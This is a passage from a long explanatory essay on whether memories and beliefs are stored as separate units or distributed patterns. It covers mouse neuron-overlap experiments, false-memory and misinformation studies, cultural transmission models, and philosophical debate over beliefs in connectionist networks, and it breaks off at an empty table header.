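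This is the clearest evidence that shared neurons can carry a connection between two memories without being necessary for either. The shared neurons may still have contributed to both memories, though. From the researchers' counts, they made up about a fifth of the neurons active for one memory and over a third of those active for the other, and a distributed memory can lose that many units and still work, as the rose network did. In a separate test, silencing the neurons that had been active during tone training did reduce freezing at the tone. Only 15 mice in all were tested for whether they still froze at the tone after the shared neurons were silenced, so a modest weakening of that memory could have gone unnoticed.

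Another of their experiments shows that disrupting one linked memory can weaken the other, even though each can be recalled without the neurons they share. After the mice tasted saccharin again, the researchers injected some of them in the amygdala with a drug that stops neurons from making new proteins. The drug weakened their aversion to saccharin. It also weakened their fear of the tone, which they had not heard that day, but only in mice whose memories were linked.

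A particulate model can explain that result only if it adds a connection between the two units, with its own strength. A model with one number for each fear has the same limitation. The mice avoided a taste and froze at a tone, and they acquired a third response, freezing at the taste, that depended on both memories. The contents of the two memories never blended, so a network of discrete, linked items would describe this behaviour quite well.

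### When the neurons change and the memory remains

All of these experiments treat a memory as belonging to a particular set of neurons, at least for a few days. Over longer periods, the set can change while the animal's behaviour stays the same, which researchers call representational drift.

Yaniv Ziv and colleagues followed hundreds of CA1 neurons over many days while mice ran along the same familiar track. According to a summary by Latuske and colleagues, about 30% of the neurons were active in any session. Of those that had a place field (a spot on the track where they fired) on one day, only 15–25% had one on another given day. So mostly different neurons represented the track on different days, but those that did return usually fired in the same spot.

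Earlier studies had found much more stability. In one, all ten place cells followed for six days or more kept their firing fields. Part of the difference may come from the method, since a neuron that keeps firing is easier to follow with an electrode. Some apparent drift could also come from an animal switching between several stable patterns for one place on different days. Latuske and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the degree of long-term stability was still unsettled. In the 2025 experiment on the retrosplenial cortex, patterns again drifted substantially over seven days, even when the mice returned to the same context. The two patterns for one context were still more alike than the patterns for two different contexts.

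Drift also complicates the evidence on linking. If a brain uses different neurons from one week to the next, memories of two boxes explored a week apart will share fewer neurons than memories of two explored on the same day, even if the brain does nothing to link them. Cai and colleagues' comparison of overlaps can't by itself show whether drift or linking caused the difference. Their experiment with the excitability drug is better evidence, because both groups of mice explored the boxes five hours apart.

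Two memories that share neurons today may share fewer or different neurons next month. If beliefs are stored in a similar way, the overlap between two beliefs can also change, and how strongly one affects the other could depend on when the person last thought of both. Drift also complicates Aunger's proposal that a meme is a state of certain neurons, copied from one brain to the next. If a mouse can still know a track after most of the neurons behind that knowledge have changed, then a belief that lasts for years may not keep the same neural state even within one brain. Something more abstract would have to last, such as the relations between patterns or their effects on behaviour, and a particulate model could still count that as one unit.

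## How people reconstruct, revise and pass on what they remember

Brain recordings can show that two memories share neurons, but researchers have to question people to find out whether one memory has changed the content of another. Psychologists have done this with word lists, stories, false news reports and drawings. They have also set up chains in which each person learns from what the previous person remembered.

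### Remembering a word that wasn't on the list

In 1995 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott gave people lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", but left out the word that connects them, here "sleep". People recalled the missing word 40% of the time in the first experiment and 55% of the time with a larger set of lists. The rate depends heavily on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott found in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* that at least 60% of people falsely recalled "sleep" and "window", but only 10% falsely recalled "king".

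According to *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, a list of four or five words can be enough to produce false memories, and people are highly confident in them. Warning people in advance reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

A distributed memory would make this mistake without any extra mechanism. In a Hopfield network, the energy of a pattern depends on a score, the sum of its squared overlaps with the stored patterns. Suppose that "sleep" overlaps by 0.25 with each of 15 listed words, and that the words have nothing else in common, so any two of them overlap by 0.25², or about 0.06. A listed word scores 1 for its overlap with itself and about 0.05 for its overlaps with the other 14. "Sleep" scores 15 × 0.25², or about 0.94, although it was not on the list, while an unrelated word scores 0.

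"Sleep" therefore resembles the mixtures that a Hopfield network can settle into. But people also recall many of the words that were on the list, so this isn't blending in the strict sense.

However, a network with one unit per word can make the same mistake. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* describes the usual explanation, in which activation spreads from the listed words to the missing one and people don't realize they only thought of that word. Small contributions from fifteen listed words would add up in a single "sleep" unit just as they do in the distributed network. So false recall is good evidence that remembering involves reconstruction, but weak evidence about how the brain stores the words.

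False memories can also outlast true ones. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review, found that recall of the listed words generally declines faster than false recall of the missing ones. Either kind of network could explain this, because the whole list supports the missing word, so recalling it doesn't depend on the memory of any single word.

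### Rebuilding a story

Frederic Bartlett described a more complicated case in 1932. He asked people in Cambridge to read a Native American story with an unfamiliar structure and recall it later, sometimes several times. They left out many details and changed others to fit their own culture. With repeated recall, each person's version became more stable, though it could be quite different from the original.

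McClelland, in *Memory as a Constructive Process*, explains these results using the fast and slow learning systems of complementary learning systems theory:

1. While a person reads the story, their existing knowledge already influences how they understand it.
2. The hippocampus quickly stores the resulting pattern of activity.
3. When the person tries to recall the story, the hippocampus restores parts of that pattern, and connections in the neocortex add whatever usually goes with those parts.
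4. Recalling the story changes connections in both systems, so the next attempt builds on the version the person has just produced.

On this account, prior knowledge can help or mislead. Both systems support memory for the pair "dog" and "bone", whereas memory for "city" and "ostrich" depends almost entirely on the hippocampus. But if people hear "dog" in one sentence and "bone" in another, they sometimes recall the two words together, along with other words from the two sentences. This recombines parts of the two memories without blending the parts themselves.

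McClelland concludes that a person can never retrieve a specific memory. This conclusion is too strong if it means recall must be inaccurate, since a Hopfield network also rebuilds its memories and can still restore one perfectly.

### Misleading information

Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going, using a different verb to describe the crash for each group. *Visual memory* reports average estimates of 32 miles per hour for "contacted", 34 for "hit", 38 for "bumped", 39 for "collided" and 41 for "smashed".

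These answers look like a blend of what people saw and what the verb suggested, but an average can't confirm this because it doesn't show how many people changed their estimates. The difference of 9 miles per hour between "contacted" and "smashed" would arise if everyone raised their estimate by 9, or if a third raised it by 27 and the rest weren't influenced.

In 1977 Loftus tested whether memories of a colour can blend. People saw slides of an accident in which a green car drove past, and some then read a question that called the car blue. When these people later picked the car's colour from a range of shades, they tended to choose blue or bluish-green. Choosing plain blue suggests that a person had accepted the new information. Choosing bluish-green is consistent with blending, but someone who remembered both colours and didn't know which was real might also choose a shade in between as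 a compromise.

Michael McCloskey, who later studied catastrophic interference in neural networks, and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that misleading information may leave the original memory intact. Suppose people see a man with a hammer, and 40% remember it. If they have to choose between a hammer and a wrench, and those who don't remember guess, 70% will answer correctly. Now suppose they read a misleading text that mentions a screwdriver, and half of those who don't remember the hammer believe it. If the choice is between a hammer and a screwdriver, only 55% will be right, even though the text didn't make anyone forget the hammer.

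McCloskey and Zaragoza tested misled people without offering them the misleading answer, and found that they did about as well as people who hadn't been misled. So the lower scores of misled people on ordinary tests, which do offer that answer, don't prove that new information overwrites the old.

*False memories and biased judgments for physical touch* reports a similar pattern in memory for an interaction between a professor and a student. Misleading information led people to make more errors in their accounts but did not directly affect how many correct details they gave. This fits the idea that the original and misleading versions both remain in memory and compete during recall, although the study could have missed a small loss of correct details.

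### Corrected misinformation

If old and new information can coexist, a claim may still influence people after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* describes the standard experiment, in which people read 10 to 15 short statements about an unfolding event. In the best-known version, a warehouse burns down, and an early statement suggests that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet. A later statement says that the closet was empty. The researchers then ask people what they remember and infer, such as what could have caused explosions during the fire.

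Many people still mention the flammable materials, even when they remember the correction. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* notes that corrections usually reduce reliance on the false claim, but often not to the level of people who never read it. A correction is more effective when it gives an alternative cause, such as arson, but *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* notes that this rarely removes the false claim's influence completely. One explanation is that people prefer a story with a discredited cause to one with no cause.

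*Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* describes another explanation, in which the claim and the correction coexist in memory and compete during retrieval. The claim can win if it is more familiar or if people forget where they read it. In this account, a belief-like state persists intact, because the person doesn't blend the two into an intermediate claim, such as a half-full closet. A question about explosions may remind them of the flammable materials, while a question about the closet reminds them of the correction.

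The effect could also occur because the correction only partly lowers readers' confidence. Suppose a reader is 90% sure there were flammable materials, and thinks the police would issue such a correction in 80% of cases where the report was false and 20% of cases where it was true. By Bayes' theorem, the odds fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, so the reader should still be 69% confident. This reader has forgotten nothing and reasoned correctly. Experiments can separate the two explanations only if they measure whether people believe the correction as well as whether they remember it.

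The effect has other limits. *Did he or didn't he?* describes mixed evidence on whether retracted accusations continue to affect people's impressions of a person. One possible reason is that an accusation in a list of unrelated facts doesn't explain any of them. Researchers had also worried that repeating a false claim to correct it would make people believe it more. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* notes that studies failed to replicate this increase in belief.

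### Small and large surprises

New information sometimes changes an old memory and is sometimes stored separately. Samuel Gershman and his colleagues argue that which happens depends on what people and animals infer about the source of the information. If the temperature around someone in a room drifts by a degree, they are probably still in the room. If it suddenly falls by twenty degrees, they have probably gone outside, and what they learn there shouldn't change their memory of the room. The underlying situation is called a latent cause because the learner has to infer it.

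In the version by Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, the probability that an old cause is active, before the learner considers what has just happened, is

P(old cause k) ∝ Σ 1/(time since event)

where the sum covers all earlier events that the learner attributed to cause k. The probability of a new cause is proportional to a constant, α. The learner multiplies each probability by how well that cause predicts the new event, and then updates each cause's associations in proportion to the result.

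In a simplified example, a memory has a value of 50, and observations from the same cause typically differ from it by 5. A new cause has a 10% chance of being active and could produce almost any value, typically one that differs from 50 by 30. The old memory moves towards the new observation by half the distance between them, multiplied by the probability that the old cause is still active.

| Difference between observation and memory | Probability of a new cause | Change in the old memory |
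|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 11% | 4.4 |
| 15 | 60% | 3.0 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.2 |

A moderate surprise changes the old memory most. A single jump from 50 to 70 barely changes it, but if the value rises to 70 in four steps of 5, the memory shifts to about 65.

Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating*, tested this idea with 32 students, who saw 12 sequences of 18 lines that changed in length and angle. In half of the sequences, all the changes were small. In the other half, the change in the middle was four times as large as the others. The first and last lines differed by about the same amount in both kinds of sequence. The students then redrew one of the first three lines.

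After gradual sequences, the students' drawings were closer to the last line and further from the first line than after sequences with a jump. A model with several latent causes predicted these drawings better than a model with only one. But they also predicted each line before seeing it, and the two models accounted for those predictions equally well.

The drawings could have shifted without the memories of different lines fusing. In Gershman and colleagues' model, each line keeps its own trace, and the person reconstructs a line by averaging over nearby traces with the same cause. Other models would instead produce this kind of shift by changing what is stored.

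Studies of fear in rats suggest that gradual change can have lasting effects. Rats that have learned to fear a tone because it signals a shock eventually stop freezing when the tone comes without the shock, but the fear often returns later. Gershman and colleagues found no sign of the fear returning when they phased out the shocks gradually. A later paper, *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, also reports longer-lasting suppression of fear when researchers reduced the strength of the shocks step by step, and attributes the benefit to a change in the original memory.

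In rats and people, hearing the tone once as a reminder, 10 minutes to an hour before a series of tones without shocks, can reduce later fear. This is strange because the reminder is itself a tone without a shock. Gershman and colleagues' theory offers an explanation, in which the reminder is evidence that the old cause is active again, so the following trials change the old association. McClelland cautions that several attempts to reproduce a related effect, in which recalling a memory makes it fragile, have failed. Older and often-recalled memories seem harder to change.

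*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* also provides direct evidence against the theory. It reports that latent-cause models couldn't explain a form of extinction that erased what animals had learned, whereas a different learning model could.

If the theory is broadly right, memory combines features of the particulate and continuous models. A learner either creates a new memory or doesn't, but the content of each memory can change by any amount. Gershman and colleagues make no strong claims about how neurons carry out these computations, so the theory is compatible with both local and distributed storage.

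### Chains of learners

Bartlett also studied what happens when memories pass from one person to the next. In serial reproduction, one person reads a story or looks at a picture and reproduces it from memory, the next person does the same with that reproduction, and so on. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Bartlett proposed that the content becomes simpler, some details become more prominent, and the rest changes to fit what people already know.

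Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish later worked out where such a chain should end. Each learner in their model has a prior, P(h), which is the probability they give to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d from the previous learner, they apply Bayes' theorem:

P(h|d) ∝ P(d|h)P(h)

They then choose a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities, called the posterior, and use it to produce data for the next learner. Suppose that the chance of each hypothesis at some point in the chain already equals its prior. The data that the next learner sees then have the probabilities

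P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h)

where the sum covers all hypotheses. The chance that the next learner chooses hypothesis h′ is

Σ P(h′|d)P(d) = P(h′)

with the sum over all possible data. This is the prior again, so once the chain reaches the prior it stays there. It also gets there from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

Suppose listeners expect a story's hero to be a warrior with 70% probability and a ghost with 30%, and that one retelling in five gives the wrong impression. The table shows the chance that each listener in the chain believes the hero is a warrior.

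| Listener | Original hero a ghost | Original hero a warrior |
|---|---|---|
| First | 48% | 80% |
| Second | 63% | 73% |
| Third | 68% | 71% |
| Fifth | 70% | 70% |

After five listeners, the story contains almost no information about the original. But no listener has blended the two versions, and both survive if many chains run side by side. Reconstruction can therefore destroy a belief's history and still preserve variety in the population.

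The proof depends on learners choosing hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior probability. If they always pick the most probable hypothesis, the same example ends with half the listeners believing in the warrior instead of 70%. If they do this and retellings mislead 35% of the time, everyone believes in the warrior from the first listener onwards, because even a retelling that points to the ghost can't outweigh the listeners' modest shared prior for the warrior.

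The first experiments broadly supported the prediction that chains move towards learners' expectations. In one, people learned a mathematical relation between two quantities from examples, and their answers became the next person's examples. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* reports that the chains moved towards preferred relations, such as a rising straight line, whatever relation they started with. A stronger test requires knowing people's expectations in advance, because otherwise researchers could claim that any result was what people expected.

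Griffiths, Brian Christian and Kalish used rules for sorting objects into categories, expecting simpler rules to be easier to learn. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* explains that each person inferred a rule from a few examples, and that rule determined the next person's examples. This design assumes that everyone has the same expectations, so the researchers also ran a version in which each chain stayed within one person.

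Passing a language along a chain of learners can change it too. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues in which people learned 27 random strings as names for shapes that varied in form, colour and movement. They were then tested, and the next person learned the names they had given. According to *Coevolution of Lexical Meaning and Pragmatic Use*, such chains generally lead to simpler and more regular languages.

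Small changes can add up as a language passes from learner to learner. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reports two experiments in which the first learner's language varied unpredictably, for example by expressing the same meaning in different ways. Each learner had only a weak tendency to make the language more regular, but the unpredictable variation eventually disappeared. If each learner removed a fifth of the irregularity, for example, only 11% would be left after ten learners. Researchers could easily miss the change if they tested only a single learner.

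Chains of AI models can show a similar drift. When one model turned text into images and another turned the images back into text, the content converged on generic visual motifs. The resemblance to human chains is suggestive, but this drift doesn't test the theorem unless researchers also measure the models' priors.

### Accurate traditions from inaccurate copying

Each listener in these chains learns from one person. In their second model, Henrich and Boyd show that a population can preserve a belief much more accurately if its members learn from several people. They assume that there are only two possible beliefs, A and B, and that learners misread another person's belief with probability u. If a share q of the population holds A, the chance that someone appears to hold A is

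p = q(1 − u) + (1 − q)u

With u at 0.2, people who each copied one person would soon lose any tradition. If everyone started with A, 80% would hold it after one step, 68% after two and 54% after five, which is close to chance.

Now each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common. The chance of adopting A is the chance that more than five of the ten appear to hold it:

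q′ = Σ [n!/(i!(n − i)!)] pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where n is 10 and the sum covers every i greater than n/2. (The table below divides ties equally between A and B, which gives the error of about 2% that Henrich and Boyd report for a population that all agrees. The formula as printed counts ties as B and gives 3.3%.)

| Share holding A | After copying one person | After copying the apparent majority of ten |
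|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 98% |
| 90% | 74% | 94% |
| 80% | 68% | 87% |
| 60% | 56% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Individuals still misread one person in five, but the errors largely cancel out. A population that starts at 60% ends at about 97%, and one that starts at 40% ends at about 3%. Two groups in the same environment can therefore keep different traditions even if no one copies beliefs reliably. This answers the objection that ideas copied so badly can't form lasting traditions.

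The same majority rule that corrects copying errors also makes it harder for a better idea to spread. Henrich and Boyd show that A can spread if its holders are twice as successful and learners prefer to observe successful people. In the example with ten people, that advantage is enough for A to spread from 3% of the population. If its holders are only one and a half times as successful, A gets stuck at about 4%.

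The model assumes that beliefs are discrete and doesn't represent how people store them. It shows that transmission in a population can be accurate without accurate copying between individuals, so a stable tradition isn't evidence either that people carry gene-like copies of a belief or that the belief is distributed.

### What EVOC can test

Gabora presented EVOC, a society of simulated agents that invent and imitate actions, as an existing model with distributed representations. Her *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) also describes its cultural representations as "neither discrete nor continuous but distributed". Whether EVOC tests her thesis about beliefs depends on what its units represent and how the agents use them.

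Each agent in EVOC has six input units, one for each arm and leg, one for the head and one for the hips, and six matching output units. Between them are six hidden units, labelled left, right, forelimb, hindlimb, symmetry and movement. An idea for an action is a pattern across the six body parts. Each action involves several units and each unit takes part in many actions, so these actions fit Hinton and colleagues' definition of a distributed representation.

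But six genes with three variants each would also fit that definition. Every gene would take part in many of the 729 possible combinations, yet inheritance would still be particulate. Each body part in EVOC has its own unit, so the code is local at the level of parts, unlike the coarse coding in Gabora's argument.

The agents' behaviour doesn't put overlapping beliefs in conflict either. In Gabora's description, an agent that imitates looks at its neighbours one by one until it finds an action better than its own, and copies it. An agent that invents changes its current action, by one body part on average, and adopts the new action only if it is better. It is more likely to try some changes, such as symmetrical ones, because of what it has learned about earlier successes. The reported results cover how good and how varied the actions are, but not whether learning one action changes an agent's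 memory of another.

The network affects invention because its hidden units detect what successful actions have in common. *The Relationship between Creativity, Imitation, and Cultural Diversity* (2014) states that the network is valuable simply because it can detect such trends. The researchers can replace the network with a simple data structure that invents at random. Comparing the two versions tests whether learned trends improve invention, but it doesn't separate the effect of distributed storage from the effect of learning, because the simple version has neither.

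EVOC's results on diversity don't settle whether that diversity depends on distributed storage. The variety of actions rises as agents try new ones and falls as they converge on the best ones. In the toolmaking task, an action scores 2.5 for each foot that stays still and 5 for moving the head. Arm and hip movements don't affect the score, so 54 different actions reach the maximum of 10. A particulate model with the same scoring would have the same 54 best actions, so its agents could remain different from each other without distributed storage.

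In *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation* (2013), Gabora acknowledges that EVOC can't solve problems that require seeing a situation in a new way. She had planned a version closer to her theory, in which context would affect groups of active microfeatures. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (2024) still describes agents whose input and output units stand for body parts.

In a direct test, researchers would have agents store several beliefs in shared weights, then teach them a new belief that overlaps with some of the old ones. They could then measure how the old beliefs changed and what the agents passed on, and compare the results with those from agents that learned equally well but stored each belief separately. If the two societies developed in the same way, distributed storage would explain how the agents remember their beliefs, but not how their culture changes.

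## Whether a distributed network can hold separate beliefs

If agents that store beliefs in shared weights don't have separate beliefs, it makes no sense to compare them with agents that store each belief separately. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some distributed networks contain nothing that matches the ordinary idea of a belief. They concluded that if human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs either.

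They defended only this conditional claim and thought it was too early to tell whether memory works that way. They also noted that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs could accept the argument and reject the networks as models of memory.

### Henry's keys and Clouseau's butler

Ramsey and colleagues start from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. They hold that this practice assumes propositional modularity, the idea that beliefs are functionally separate, have meanings, and individually cause behaviour and other beliefs.

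If beliefs are separate, a person can lose just one. For example, Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. He can still know everything about cars and refrigerators that he needed to know to have that belief. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that requiring beliefs to be lost one at a time is a little too strict. Beliefs often disappear in small groups. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that nobody can call him.

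In the example about causes, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and either belief is enough to show that the butler is lying. If Clouseau draws that conclusion, folk psychology assumes there is a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. He may have had the belief about the hotel for a long time without using it in this case.

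A particulate model has these properties by design. A network with a separate unit for each proposition also has them, because removing one unit deletes one belief, and a search can reach its answer without activating the unit for "Cats have paws".

Ramsey and colleagues aimed their argument at networks that meet three conditions. The network must spread its information over many weights, its individual hidden units (those between input and output) must have no clear meaning, and its designers must offer it as a theory of memory, not as an account of how brains implement some other theory. Hinton and colleagues preferred to see distributed representations as a way to implement more abstract schemes, so they could avoid the argument's conclusion by rejecting the third condition.

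### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A, which has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encode an animal and the other eight a property, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions and six false ones, until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It then correctly classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training data.

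The network's knowledge is stored in 68 weights and five biases, which are constants that units add to their input. Many of these numbers contribute to each answer, and each contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore say that it makes no sense to ask whether the network used its representation of a particular proposition on a given occasion.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, but with one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Either network could model a person who believes that dogs have fur, as could countless others with different training data. In folk psychology, people with that belief form a real category, but Ramsey and colleagues argue that the networks that could model them, described in terms of units and weights,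 are only a "chaotically disjunctive set".

The choice of codes makes the example weaker than it looks. Fur, paws, legs and fleas each switch on at least four property units, whereas scales, fins and gills each switch on two. A network could therefore answer all 16 propositions, and the two new ones about cats, using the single rule that dogs and cats have the properties with many active units and fish have those with few. If Network A learned something like this, it contains one generalisation rather than 16 overlapping beliefs, which would explain why nobody could find the 16 separately.

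The added proposition is also easy to isolate. The code for "eggs" switches on two input units that are off in all the other propositions. Changing only the eight weights from those two units to the hidden units could make Network A respond to "Fish have eggs" exactly as it does to "Fish have gills". Its other 16 answers would stay the same, and restoring the eight weights would delete the new belief. Network B's weights differ so widely from Network A's because Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on all 17 propositions together, not because adding one proposition required so many changes.

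This doesn't refute their argument, since "Fish have eggs" is easy to remove only because part of its code is local. Neither "Dogs have fur" nor "Dogs have paws" has an input unit of its own, so changing the network's answer to one without affecting the other would take a coordinated change to shared weights.

### Patterns, tendencies and regions

Ramsey and colleagues admit that a network might store propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed, and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument. They think it is up to critics to show that this is likely. Critics have proposed several places where the separate beliefs might be.

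One proposal is that each belief is a pattern of activity. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and every other proposition produces a different pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last much longer than these patterns. Most people who believe that kangaroos are marsupials have believed it for years while hardly ever thinking about it, but a network has only one pattern of activity at a time.

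A belief could instead be the network's lasting tendency to produce a pattern, much as sugar is soluble even when dry. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these tendencies last but deny that they are separate, because the same weights produce every pattern. They see no sense in which Clouseau's tendency to produce the train pattern could be active while his tendency to produce the hotel pattern was not.

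Under the philosopher Andy Clark's test, which doesn't require separate parts, a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich answers with the Clouseau example again. Suppose the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly rule out the belief about the train as the cause. Stich is right that the test fails here, but it fails for any cause that has a backup, so we learn little about networks in particular from the failure.

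The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky looked for beliefs at a higher level of description. One way to do this is to treat Network A's 73 weights and biases as a single point in a space with 73 dimensions. One region of that space contains every network of this design that accepts "Dogs have fur", and another contains every network that accepts "Dogs have paws". Networks A and B are at different points, but each is in both regions, so they have something in common. A network can also lose one belief by leaving that belief's region while staying in the others. But being in a region isn't an event inside the network, so this description can't identify the belief that led Clouseau to his conclusion.

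In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offer a counterexample instead. They dispute the assumption that activating the units and connections that store one representation must also activate every other representation stored there. Egan describes their example as a very simple distributed network that can gain or lose a single representation. A defender of the original argument can question whether the separable parts of any such network are really distributed, since in the eggs example they were not.

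### What people assume about beliefs

Other critics deny that folk psychology includes any claim about how brains or networks store beliefs. Egan argues that Ramsey and colleagues move too quickly from "no separate part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition causes nothing". To justify that step, they would have to show that distributed representations have no effects, and they don't try to.

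Egan compares a belief to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. The gene has a distinct role in genetics, but the complicated chemical structure it consists of may have no special role in biochemistry. Geneticists are still right that the gene causes the disease. In the same way, folk psychology describes what beliefs do and leaves open what they consist of. Children can attribute beliefs to other people by age six or seven, but Egan finds no evidence that they have a view on whether causes must be separate parts of a mind. On this account folk psychology could still be false, for example if most apparent people were robots under remote control.

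Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, presents the issue as a dilemma. If propositional modularity means only that some mechanism produces separate beliefs, discoveries about networks can't refute it. If it means that the mechanism has a separate part for each belief, such discoveries could refute it, but nobody has shown that ordinary people assume this.

These replies make it hard to conclude that beliefs don't exist. They do less to settle whether beliefs in a distributed network are separate, because Egan still accepts that particular beliefs cause particular actions. Geneticists can alter one gene and see what changes. The equivalent test for Clouseau would be to disable his belief about the train while leaving his belief about the hotel intact, even if that took small changes all over his brain. Whether this is possible is an experimental question.

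Stich himself came to doubt the larger conclusion that beliefs don't exist. A theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as astronomers before Copernicus were about the planets, or it can describe things that don't exist, such as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released. Stich thought that no correct theory of reference would decide between these possibilities in a case like belief, so the claim that beliefs don't exist may be neither true nor false. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's work, Stich (1994) adds that philosophers, himself included, had been guessing what ordinary people assume about beliefs when they should have been collecting evidence.

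### Parts inside a belief

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different problem for distributed networks, which they called systematicity. Beliefs seem to have parts that people can recombine, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain in a system that stores sentences, because both thoughts use the same symbols in a different order. A distributed network may have no such reusable parts. Egan describes an example of Smolensky's in which a network's patterns for coffee in a cup, coffee in a jar and coffee with sugar have only a "family resemblance", with no pattern for coffee common to all three.

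Clark suggested that people may acquire systematic thought by learning a systematic public language, without a built-in symbolic system. As Stich reports, Clark also pointed out that Fodor himself doubted that symbolic systems could explain how people take everything they know into account when deciding what to believe. Networks are comparatively good at weighing many considerations at once, so Clark thought each approach had a serious gap. Stich objects that Clark ignored older symbolic programs that recognised patterns as accurately as networks and learned faster.

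Smolensky's more direct answer was the tensor product, a way to build patterns whose parts can be recovered. It represents each thing and each role as a pattern, and binds a thing to a role by multiplying every element of the thing's pattern by every element of the role's. The pattern for a whole proposition is the sum of its bindings.

Suppose that John is (3, 1) and Mary is (1, 2), and that the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). Binding a thing to a role then takes four units:

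| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as beloved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **John loves Mary** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| John as beloved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **Mary loves John** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

To find the lover in the first proposition, the network adds units 1 and 2, adds units 3 and 4, and halves the results. This gives (3, 1), which is John. Subtracting instead of adding gives the beloved, (1, 2), which is Mary. The same steps return Mary as the lover and John as the beloved for the second proposition. Every unit contributes to both people and both roles, and the patterns for John and Mary overlap, but the network recovers each pattern exactly, because the two roles are orthogonal.

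Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that John and Mary aren't really present in such a pattern. They argued that only the four sums exist in the network, and that something that doesn't exist can't cause anything. But if a later unit's weights perform the calculation above, it can respond to John as lover and ignore him as beloved, so it is hard to see what causal power is missing. Egan criticises a similar inference, that something isn't a cause because it isn't a separate part.

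Tensor products also have a limit that matters more for separate beliefs, because the binding problem returns when a network adds propositions together. The patterns for "John loves Mary" and "Sue loves Tom" have the same sum as the patterns for "John loves Tom" and "Sue loves Mary". The network can keep the two propositions apart by binding each one to a label pattern, which doubles the number of units if the labels have two elements. Recoverable parts therefore explain how one proposition can have a structure, but a network that holds several propositions in its activity at once still needs something to separate them.

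### Separating functions that share units

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether they could disable one function of a network without damaging another that uses the same units. They looked for double dissociations, in which one kind of damage impairs the first function and spares the second, while another kind does the reverse. Neuroscientists treat double dissociations as the best evidence that two functions are separate.

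Damaging single units can be the wrong way to test whether two functions are separable. Suppose that one function uses a number a, another uses a number b, and two units have the activations a + b and a − b. Half the sum of the activations gives a, and half the difference gives b. Silencing either unit disrupts both functions. But if an experimenter subtracts a from both units, leaving b and −b, the first function receives 0 and the second still receives b, so the functions are completely separable even though they share both units.

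Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks and focused on two that have little in common. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. They divided each network's activity into a part for each task and a remainder, then set one part to zero at every step while the network worked. Their index of double dissociation is

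index = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

where a drop is a loss of accuracy, and a negative result counts as zero. If removing the two parts lowered accuracy on their own tasks by 60 and 50 percentage points and on the other task by 10 and 5, the index would be 0.50 − 0.10, or 0.40.

They divided the activity in three ways. The strictest assigned whole units to tasks. The second rotated the space of activity patterns before dividing it, as in the example with a and b. The third allowed any reversible linear map, within limits, so the directions for the two tasks didn't have to be at right angles. The table gives the index for networks with tanh units, whose activations stay between −1 and 1, and for networks with softplus units, whose activations never go below zero.

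| Division of the activity | Tanh networks | Softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
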